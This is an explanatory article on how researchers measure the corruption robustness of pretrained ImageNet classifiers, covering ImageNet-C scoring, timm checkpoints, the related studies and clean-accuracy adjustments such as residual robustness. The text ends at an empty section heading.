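# What large collections of pretrained image classifiers show about architecture and corruption error

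## Corrupted images, pretrained classifiers and the question asked of them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and researchers usually compare them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. The usual measure is clean accuracy, the share of ImageNet's 50,000 unaltered validation images that a network labels correctly. Photographs taken outside a benchmark are often lower in quality because cameras shake, lenses ice over, and software compresses files. Corruption robustness is a classifier's ability to label images correctly despite such damage.

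More than a thousand trained classifiers are free to download, so a researcher can run hundreds of them on the same corrupted images, without training any, and look for design attributes associated with lower error. The results are hard to interpret because the networks in a public collection differ in many ways at once. A newer design, for example, is often also more accurate on clean images or trained on more data.

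### ImageNet-C and its scores

The standard set of corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of artificial corruption, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation images.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
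| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some of these imitate a physical cause. Shot noise, for example, comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, can come from bit errors. Each type has five levels of severity, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 distinct corruptions and 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the code also adds random variation within a level, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. All the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

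The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles types of corruption that were absent from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They allow any other training data, as well as ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, and they supply four further corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The benchmark averages performance over corruptions that do not depend on the network being tested. Adversarial robustness is a different property, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could tailor to one particular classifier.

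The main score compares a network with AlexNet, an early convolutional network that serves as the baseline. Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the error rate of network $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) for that type is

$$CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and papers normally give it as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hard corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of images with impulse noise but 56.5% of those with altered brightness.

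A network can get a low mCE simply by being accurate to begin with. The second score, relative mCE, therefore counts only the errors that corruption adds. It subtracts each network's clean error at every severity before dividing:

$$\text{Relative } CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

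For example, AlexNet's error on Gaussian noise averages 88.6% over the five severities. The published scores imply an average of about 70.9% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, so its corruption error is 70.9 / 88.6, or 80%. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean images and ResNet-50 mislabels 23.9%. Noise therefore adds 45.1 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 47.0 to ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise increases its error slightly more.

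The two scores can differ much more than this. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77% and a relative corruption error of 132%. Compression is a mild corruption that adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error, so a network whose error rises by a few points more than that has a high relative corruption error.

### Terms for describing an architecture

A *convolutional network* slides small grids of learned weights across the image. Each grid responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses over larger areas. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, an operation called self-attention updates each patch's list with information from all the others, in proportions that depend on the patches' content.

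Both kinds of network begin with a *stem*, the first layer or layers, which turn pixels into features. In a vision transformer the stem is the patch embedding, which converts each patch into a list of numbers. *Depth* is the number of successive layers or blocks, and *width* is the number of values (channels) the network holds for each image position. The base-sized vision transformer has a depth of 12 blocks and a width of 768. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, it works on a grid of 14 by 14 positions from the first block to the last. A network that keeps one resolution throughout is *isotropic*. A *hierarchical* network lowers its resolution in stages, usually growing wider as it does so. ResNet-50, for example, is hierarchical and reduces an image of the same size to a grid of 7 by 7.

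The *token mixer* is the operation that passes information between image positions. It may be convolution, self-attention, simple pooling, a small fully connected network (an MLP) or a state-space layer, which scans the positions in sequence. Token mixer and hierarchy are separate choices. For example, the Swin Transformer uses self-attention in a hierarchical layout, and ConvMixer uses convolution in an isotropic one. A difference in error between "transformers" and "convolutional networks" may therefore come from attributes other than the token mixer.

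Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. *Batch normalization* rescales each channel by its mean and spread over a batch of training images, and at test time it normally uses averages stored during training. *Layer normalization* computes the mean and spread from each input separately. The difference could matter for corrupted images, since noise or fog shifts these statistics away from the stored averages. ResNets traditionally use batch normalization and vision transformers use layer normalization, so the type of normalization also tends to vary with the architecture family.

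### timm and its checkpoint names

Many studies of this kind take their networks from timm (PyTorch Image Models), an open-source library that the engineer Ross Wightman started in 2019. It contains models, training scripts and pretrained weights from many research groups, and version 1.0.31 came out on November 3, 2026, according to PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025) lists 1,163 trained sets of weights, called checkpoints, in May 2023 and 1,047 architectures a year later. A single architecture may have many checkpoints.

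Since December 2022, timm has named its checkpoints with the architecture, a full stop, and then a tag for the training. In `vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k`, the architecture is `vit_base_patch16_224` and the training tag is `augreg_in21k_ft_in1k`.

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `vit_base` | Vision transformer of the base size |
| `patch16` | The stem uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels |
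| `224` | Input images of 224 by 224 pixels |
| `augreg` | Training recipe with a particular mix of augmentation and regularization |
| `in21k` | First training on ImageNet-21k |
| `ft_in1k` | Fine-tuning (further training) on ImageNet-1k |

ImageNet-1k is the standard set of 1,000 categories. Its much larger parent, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million images in 21,843 classes, according to Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)*. The chip designer Arm converted the checkpoint described there to run on phones, and measured the original's accuracy on uncorrupted images at 84.22%.

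The naming scheme makes some useful comparisons easy to find. One sibling, Hugging Face's *vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in1k*, has the same architecture and the same recipe tag but learned from ImageNet-1k alone, so the pair differs mainly in training data. Another sibling differs in its stem. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch8_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k* describes a network with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which turns an image into 785 lists of numbers where the 16-pixel version produces 197. (Each count is the number of patches plus one extra list that summarizes the image.)

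Still, a model's name leaves out the token mixer, the normalization type and the exact depth and width, so a researcher has to look these up in the code. In Hugging Face's *HParams*, the library's page on training settings, Wightman writes that recipe tags relate models only "roughly" to families of settings, and that not every training run has a record. Two checkpoints with the same tag may therefore have been trained somewhat differently. A published score may also come from a test at a different resolution from the one in the name. The changelog lists a ResNet-50 variant trained at 224 pixels as scoring 80.95% when tested at that size and 81.84% when tested at 288.

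### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich used their benchmark to test whether newer, better architectures were also more robust. They tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. The table gives the results for ten of these networks, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
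| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, while the relative mCE rose slightly, from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that gains in clean accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

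That conclusion depends partly on how one adjusts for clean accuracy. Averaged over all 75 corruptions, their figures put AlexNet's error at about 79% and ResNet-50's at about 61%. Corruption therefore lowers AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37, a difference that the relative mCE reflects. But AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, since it labels only 56.5% of clean images correctly. As a proportion of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 keeps about 51% and AlexNet about 37%, so the newer network looks clearly more robust. Neither calculation shows how much accuracy a network of a given quality should be expected to lose. Later studies often estimate that from many models at once and score each network by its distance from the trend. This distance is the network's residual robustness, usually called effective robustness in the literature.

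The bottom four rows of the table give a second reason for caution. DenseNets, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and ResNeXts, which split their convolutions into parallel groups, also beat AlexNet on relative mCE. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE. Networks with nearly equal clean accuracy can also have very different mCEs. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 differ by 0.8 points in clean error but by 8.8 in mCE. So clean accuracy accounts for much of the variation, but architecture may explain some of the rest.

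It is much harder to tell from ten networks which part of the architecture is responsible. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that greater depth, width and feature sharing between layers might all improve robustness further. ResNet-50 has a slightly higher relative mCE than the smaller ResNet-18, but the larger DenseNet and ResNeXt do clearly better than their smaller versions. However, DenseNet-161 is deeper and wider than DenseNet-121 and has a clean error 2.7 points lower, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of depth, width and clean error. Comparing VGG-19 with and without batch normalization is simpler, but clean error also differs between those two networks, falling from 27.6% to 25.8% with batch normalization.

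Large model collections can help because, among hundreds of checkpoints, some will match in clean accuracy but differ in design. However, these checkpoints do not all share one training set, as those in the 2019 comparison did. If most of the transformers in a sample were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and most of the convolutional networks were not, an effect of the data could be mistaken for an effect of self-attention. A useful study therefore has to hold both clean accuracy and training data fixed. No published study appears to do this for architecture family, depth, width, hierarchy, token mixer and normalization together, using ImageNet-C error across hundreds of models. The evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the problem.

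The question for all of them is whether a given design attribute predicts corruption error among models with equal clean accuracy and equal training data. Let $R$ be a model's corruption error, $A$ its clean accuracy, $D$ its training data and $X$ the attribute. The attribute is informative if the expected error $\mathbb{E}[R \mid A, D, X]$ changes with $X$ when $A$ and $D$ are fixed.

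## Choosing the models and the corruption score

To test whether an attribute predicts corruption error, a researcher needs a table with one row per checkpoint, listing its corruption error, clean accuracy, training data and design attributes. Building the table takes four steps, and the choices made in them can change which architectures rank best.

The researcher first selects checkpoints, either all those in a collection that will run or only those that meet some condition, such as training on ImageNet-1k alone. The researcher then sets the preprocessing, which resizes, crops and rescales the pixel values of each image file to produce a network's input. Every model labels the clean and the corrupted images, and the researcher reduces each model's thousands of labels to one score or a few. Finally, the researcher records each model's attributes, using its name and the library's code.

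The table below shows four such rows. The accuracies come from *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), in which Kim, Kawano and colleagues tested 1,174 timm models on photographs with added Gaussian noise.

| Checkpoint | Depth | Width | Input side (pixels) | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in1k` | 12 | 768 | 224 | ImageNet-1k | 79.15 | 62.21 |
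| `vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k` | 12 | 768 | 224 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 84.53 | 71.19 |
| `vit_base_patch16_384.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k` | 12 | 768 | 384 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 85.99 | 70.89 |
| `vit_large_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k` | 24 | 1,024 | 224 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 85.84 | 76.62 |

All four networks are isotropic vision transformers with layer normalization and 16-pixel patches. A full table would have columns for these attributes, but these rows can't show their effects because the attributes don't vary here. The first two rows, the siblings described earlier, form a matched comparison, meaning they differ in only one recorded attribute. The base and large models differ in both depth and width, so no statistical method could separate those two effects using these rows alone.

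Coding also involves judgement. A hierarchical network has a different width at each stage, so the researcher must decide whether to record the first, the last or an average. Some networks use convolution in their early stages and self-attention later, so they need their own category under "token mixer".

### The main studies

Studies choose their models in different ways. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) used every distinct network from NAS-Bench-201, a set of small architectures that covers all combinations of a few building blocks. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) and *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested several dozen well-known models on new kinds of altered images. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) mostly kept the architecture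 constant and varied the training augmentation.

| Study | Models | Source | Corruptions | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1,174 | timm | Gaussian noise | Accuracy, rank difference |
| Jung and colleagues | 6,466 | NAS-Bench-201 | The 15 ImageNet-C types, on CIFAR images | Accuracy |
| Mintun and colleagues | 13 (on ImageNet) | Eight ResNet-50s, five other published models | ImageNet-C and 10 new types | Error rate |
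| Li and colleagues | 58 | Published models | 6 artificial distortions | Accuracy on 16 broad classes |
| Dünkel and colleagues | More than 40 | Published models | 14 generated style and weather changes | Relative corruption error |

No study in the table combines many full-sized ImageNet models with many corruption types. Kim and colleagues tested over a thousand models on one type of corruption. Jung and colleagues used all 15 types, but their networks classify images of 32 by 32 pixels.

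### Resolution, cropping and pixel scaling

The stored ImageNet-C files measure 224 by 224 pixels, but many checkpoints are designed for larger inputs. A researcher can run each model at its native resolution or run all of them at a common one, and either choice affects the comparison.

Running a 384-pixel model at its native resolution means enlarging the stored 224-pixel image, so that each original pixel covers about three new ones. Interpolating between neighbouring pixels turns fine noise into coarser, smoother blotches. Running the model at 224 pixels avoids this, but the model was not trained at that size, and its clean accuracy may fall.

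A third option is to resize the original ImageNet photographs for each model and then add the corruption. Noise then has the same strength per pixel for every model, but blur is not comparable, because a blur 10 pixels wide spans 4.5% of a 224-pixel image and only 2.6% of a 384-pixel one. Shrinking a large photograph after adding noise would remove some of the noise, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. A study should therefore record input size as an attribute and ideally repeat part of the test at a second resolution.

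The usual ImageNet test procedure scales the shorter side of a photograph to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224. The ImageNet-C images have already been scaled and cropped this way, so a script that repeats the procedure enlarges them and discards another 23% of their area. If the clean photographs go through the procedure only once, the difference between clean and corrupted accuracy wrongly includes the effect of the second crop.

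Before an image enters a network, the software subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. These constants differ between checkpoints, which is easy to overlook. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual ImageNet standard deviations are about 0.225, and another common set uses 0.5. Using the wrong set changes the brightness and contrast of every image the network receives. The constants can also affect sensitivity to noise. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained by OpenAI on images and captions, and its accuracy on noisy photographs of objects was 76.9% with the original constants and 86.9% with the 0.5 set.

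### Stored files or fresh corruptions

Stored files give every model exactly the same images, so any difference in score comes from the models or their preprocessing, and results can be compared between papers. However, saving the files as JPEGs alters the noise. Mintun and colleagues applied all their corruptions in memory instead, and warn that the two methods can give different results, especially for corruptions with a lot of fine detail.

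Generating corruptions during the test also lets the researcher choose the strength and the resolution. But the random noise then differs between models unless the program fixes the random seed for each image. The strengths may also differ from the benchmark's. For example, Kim and colleagues drew the standard deviation of their noise at random between 20% and 44% of the full pixel range, so their scores do not correspond to any single severity level of ImageNet-C. Results from fresh corruptions and stored files should not go in the same table column.

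### Near-duplicates and familiar corruptions

Public collections contain many checkpoints that are almost the same model. Kim and colleagues list `vit_base_patch16_224` with both the tag `augreg_in21k_ft_in1k` and the tag `augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k`. These two checkpoints have the same architecture and training data, and their accuracy differs by 0.57 points on clean images and 3.3 points on noisy images. Versions for 224 and 384 pixels also often share their first round of training. A simple average therefore counts a design with ten checkpoints ten times, although the ten are not independent evidence about the design.

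Duplicates also distort ranks. In the same list, the models ranked 129th and 145th on clean images differ by only 0.19 percentage points. When scores are this close, adding or removing a few closely related models can change another model's rank by several places. A researcher can keep one checkpoint per architecture, average the related ones, or keep them all and account for their dependence in the statistics.

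The choice of models must also account for their training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues showed that avoiding those exact corruptions is not enough. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and trained a network with each of the 512 combinations of nine ordinary image transformations. They then used the internal features of a separate network to measure how closely the transformed training images resembled each corruption.

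For 12 of the 15 corruptions, greater similarity went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Some of the similarities are easy to miss. Overlaying shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur, and solarizing an image inserts bright pixels, as impulse noise does. A little exposure to a corruption may be enough to keep error on it low. Networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise had low error on impulse noise until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

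Models trained on web images may have seen corrupted images even without augmentation. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of hundreds of millions of web images, and easily found ones with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage like those in ImageNet-C. A low error on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a web-trained model has learned to handle these corruptions from examples. A study can exclude web-trained models or record their training data in detail, but it cannot treat them as equivalent to models trained on ImageNet alone.

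### Whether one average is enough

Two models can have similar average scores but fail on different images. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) gives results for a network trained in the standard way and one trained on automatically generated difficult images.

| Training | mCE (%) | Noise error (%) | Blur error (%) | Weather error (%) | Digital error (%) |
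|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.4 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 53.1 | 62.2 |
| With generated images | 83.5 | 85.3 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 56.1 |

The two mCEs differ by 1.1 points, but the standard network's error averages about 8 points lower on the seven noise and blur corruptions and about 5 points higher on the eight weather and digital corruptions. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how many corruptions of each kind the benchmark includes.

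These networks differ in training. Testing whether architecture can produce the same kind of disagreement requires many architectures trained with a single recipe, and NAS-Bench-201 provides them. Each of its networks repeats a small block called a cell. A cell has six connections, each performing one of five operations: a 1 by 1 convolution, a 3 by 3 convolution, average pooling, passing the input on unchanged, or discarding the input. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells. Many of them perform the same computation, which leaves 6,466 distinct networks.

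Jung and colleagues tested all 6,466 networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the counterparts of ImageNet-C for small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Training used only random flipping and cropping as augmentation, so no network had the advantage of having seen similar corruptions. For CIFAR-10-C at the middle severity, they ranked the networks separately under each corruption and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Jung and colleagues found the rankings mostly uncorrelated and concluded that different architectures are sensitive to different corruptions.

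Some of the disagreement may be chance, since small random differences between training runs can reorder networks of nearly equal accuracy. Average accuracy over all corruptions also follows clean accuracy more closely than the individual rankings suggest. When Jung and colleagues ran a search program that looked only for high clean accuracy, it found networks that averaged 56.9% on CIFAR-10-C, close to the 58.6% of the best network in the set. The network with the best clean accuracy and the one with the best mean corrupted accuracy differ in two of their six operations. The average can therefore identify networks that do well overall, but it doesn't show which corruptions they handle badly.

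NAS-Bench-201 provides little evidence about most of the attributes in question. Its networks differ only in the operations inside the cell. They all have the same stem, number of cells and channel widths, so the dataset does not test the effects of depth or width, and none of them uses self-attention. The arrangement of operations may still matter when size is constant. Among the 408 networks with exactly two 3 by 3 convolutions and no 1 by 1 convolutions in each cell, most of the 20 with the highest mean corrupted accuracy have the two convolutions one after the other.

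Averaging over severity can also hide changes in how architectures rank. Dünkel and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths and found that the ranking of architectures changed with the strength. A study of design attributes should therefore report results for each corruption type, or at least for the four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), alongside the average. The case for a general effect is much stronger if an attribute is associated with lower error in all four groups than if its advantage comes only from noise.

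### ImageNet-C-bar and 3D Common Corruptions

If rankings differ between corruptions within ImageNet-C, they may also differ between ImageNet-C and other test sets. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They created 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns, and selected the 10 that least resembled ImageNet-C in a network's internal features. They set the corruption strengths so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have about the same average error on both sets.

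Every special augmentation method tested did worse on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points, and the order of the methods changed. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, went from 49.3% to 56.6% error and fell from fifth of eight to seventh. Its training images resemble ImageNet-C's noise, an advantage that largely disappeared with the new corruptions. Networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation behaved differently.

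| Network | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on weakly labelled images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |

The only two networks that change places here were 0.1 points apart on ImageNet-C. This suggests that differences between architectures carry over better than differences between augmentation methods. But the comparison includes only five networks, and most are far apart in error. A test of design attributes would need many models of similar clean accuracy, whose order is likely to be less stable.

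Another weakness of ImageNet-C is that its corruptions ignore the depth of the scene. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 corruptions, 17 of which use the geometry of the scene. Their fog obscures distant objects more, because the share of light that reaches the camera from a point at distance $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ sets the density of the fog. Their motion blur affects near objects more than far ones. ImageNet has no depth measurements, so they estimated distances with a neural network to make an ImageNet version of the test.

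The general trends on the 3D version matched those on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. ANT trains a classifier on noise designed to mislead it, while AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. ANT beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two do about equally well on the 3D version. This comparison covers models known for their robust training methods, so it cannot show whether architectures would rank the same way on both.

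### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for models trained on web images. Its six distortions are so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with geometric shapes. The others scatter small image patches over it, shift parts of it sideways, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Models sort the test's more than 130,000 images into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat". These broad classes made it possible to test people on the same task.

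Across 40 models, Kendall's tau between accuracy on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs have the same order on both tests and the rest reverse. Li and colleagues included only models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, which probably lowered tau, since models of similar quality change places more easily.

Average accuracy on LAION-C also hides differences between models. BEiT-v2-L, a large vision transformer trained partly by filling in hidden pieces of images, averages 47.7%, and a base-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k averages 47.1%. With scattered patches, BEiT-v2-L scores 43.8% and the base-sized model 17.6%, but with geometric shapes, BEiT-v2-L scores 11.8% and the base-sized model 42.4%. Both distortions cover parts of the object, so even corruptions that seem closely related can reverse which of two models is more accurate.

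### CNS-Bench

CNS-Bench replaces simple image operations with changes made by an image generator. Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a program that produces pictures from text, to create images of 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained small add-ons to the program, each of which introduces one change at adjustable strength, so the same scene can go from light snow to deep snow. The benchmark includes six weather changes and eight style changes, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. An automatic filter removes pictures that no longer show the intended object, leaving about 192,000 images.

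The architecture comparison uses five networks of roughly similar size, all trained with labels on ImageNet-1k. Both error scores in the table are calculated as they are for ImageNet-C, but scaled so that AlexNet scores 1 instead of 100.

| Network | Token mixer | Accuracy on unchanged generated images (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-B | State-space layer | 91 | 0.371 | 0.574 |
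| DeiT3-B | Self-attention | 91 | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | 93 | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolution | 89 | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B | Self-attention | 87 | 0.569 | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude from the relative error that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. However, ConvNeXt has the lowest plain corruption error. It loses more accuracy than VMamba when the images change, but its accuracy is higher to begin with. The best model therefore depends on whether one wants the fewest mistakes or the smallest loss of accuracy. The lead of state-space models is also based on a single checkpoint.

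The ranking of the networks also varies with the type and strength of the change. ViT-B loses less accuracy than the other networks under a mild painting style but more under a strong one. Results for styles may not apply to corruption in the usual sense, because a cartoon of a dog differs from a photograph in far more than image quality. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that generated pictures can also carry the generator's biases.

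The largest gap between neighbouring designs in the table comes mainly from the training recipe. ViT-B and DeiT3-B are vision transformers of the same size with 16-pixel patches, but their relative errors are 0.926 and 0.610. That difference is larger than the one between VMamba-B and ResNet-152. Pretraining the ViT-B on ImageNet-21k lowers its relative error to 0.722, which would move it from last place to ahead of ResNet-152.

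## Adjusting for clean accuracy

On CNS-Bench, whether ConvNeXt or VMamba is more robust depends on how one adjusts for clean accuracy. The five main measures rest on different assumptions about how much accuracy a model should lose. In the table, $A$ is a model's clean accuracy, $C$ is its accuracy on corrupted images, and $A_0$ and $C_0$ are the same figures for AlexNet.

| Measure | Formula | Two models count as equally robust if they |
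|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | $A - C$ | lose the same number of percentage points |
| Retained accuracy | $C / A$ | keep the same proportion of their accuracy |
| Relative corruption error | $(A - C)/(A_0 - C_0)$ | lose the same number of points on that corruption type |
| Rank difference | $\text{rank}(C) - \text{rank}(A)$ | move the same number of places |
| Residual robustness | $C - \beta(A)$ | lie the same distance above or below a fitted line $\beta$ |

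The absolute drop tends to make weak models look robust, since a model that labels only 10% of clean images correctly cannot lose more than 10 points. Retained accuracy avoids that problem, but using it to compare models assumes that losses are proportional to clean accuracy, which may not be true.

For a single corruption type, the relative corruption error is a model's absolute drop in accuracy divided by a constant, AlexNet's drop on the same corruption, so models rank in the same order on both measures. The average over all types, relative mCE, gives mild corruptions more weight. With the AlexNet errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, losing one more point of accuracy to brightness raises a model's relative mCE almost four times as much as losing one more to impulse noise.

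Rank difference does not measure the size of the gaps between models. A model ranked near the top on clean images also has little room to move up, which can distort comparisons of designs that differ in clean accuracy, such as models with small and large patches.

### Distance from a fitted line

Residual robustness adjusts for clean accuracy using a trend estimated from many models rather than a fixed assumption. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and applied it to 204 ImageNet models.

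The researcher first chooses the baseline models that set the trend. Taori and colleagues used only "standard" ones, which learned from ImageNet-1k alone and had no special training for robustness. Next, a logit transform converts both accuracies:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line through the raw figures would eventually predict impossible values. The logit of accuracy has no such limits. It also gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so an improvement from 80% to 90%, which halves the errors, counts as much as one from 50% to 69%.

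The researcher then fits a straight line to the transformed accuracies of the baseline models, with intercept $a$ and slope $b$. Converting the line's prediction back into an ordinary accuracy gives $\beta(A)$, and the residual $\rho$ is the difference between the actual and predicted figures:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(A)) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(A), \qquad \rho = C - \beta(A)$$

Taori and colleagues give the residuals of three specially trained networks on corrupted images. These imply a line relating the logit of clean accuracy to the logit of corrupted accuracy, with an intercept of about −1.84 and a slope of about 1.4. DenseNet-121 has a clean accuracy of 74.4%, whose logit is 1.07. The line predicts a logit of −0.34 on corrupted images, or an accuracy of 41.5%. The actual accuracy is 43.5%, so the residual is +2.0 points.

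The next table applies the same line to six ordinary networks, using accuracies from Taori and colleagues' list. Corrupted accuracy is averaged over 38 tests, including all the ImageNet-C corruptions. The residuals are approximate, and the rank differences refer only to these six networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Retained accuracy (%) | Rank difference | Residual (points) |
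|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 0 | +3 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 28.6 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 0 | −4 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 55.7 | 0 | +5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 43.5 | 30.9 | 58.5 | −1 | +2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 34.5 | 54.6 | +1 | −3 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.7 | 61.8 | 21.0 | 74.6 | 0 | +3 |

ResNet-50 retains a larger share of its accuracy under corruption than AlexNet does, but its residual is about 6 points lower because ordinary networks as accurate as ResNet-50 usually retain even more.

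Rank difference can miss large differences in robustness. GoogLeNet and VGG-11 both have a rank difference of 0, although GoogLeNet is 10 points more accurate on corrupted images and only 0.8 points more accurate on clean ones. Taori and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture adds little robustness beyond what higher clean accuracy would predict, but their study concentrated on natural photographs. The residuals of GoogLeNet and VGG-11 differ by only 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, but by about 9 points on corrupted images. Clean accuracy cannot explain that gap, though some of it may come from the training recipe.

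A model's residual on one test set is also a weak predictor of its residual on another. Among the models with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between residuals on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2.

A residual depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. Those models' residuals average roughly zero, so the measure compares architectures with one another and cannot show that all of them are fragile. If nearly all the baseline models are convolutional networks, a transformer's residual measures how much its corruption error differs from that of convolutional networks with the same clean accuracy. Adding many transformers to the baseline would move the fitted line towards them and shrink their residuals.

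A model with a high residual can still be less accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary model. One ResNet-50 in the collection, trained to resist adversarial attacks, scores 62.4% on clean images and 32.4% on corrupted ones. Its residual is about +8, but an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 41.6% on the corrupted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the difference in corrupted accuracy between a modified model and the original, which here is −9.2 points.

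### Why accuracies tend to fall on a line

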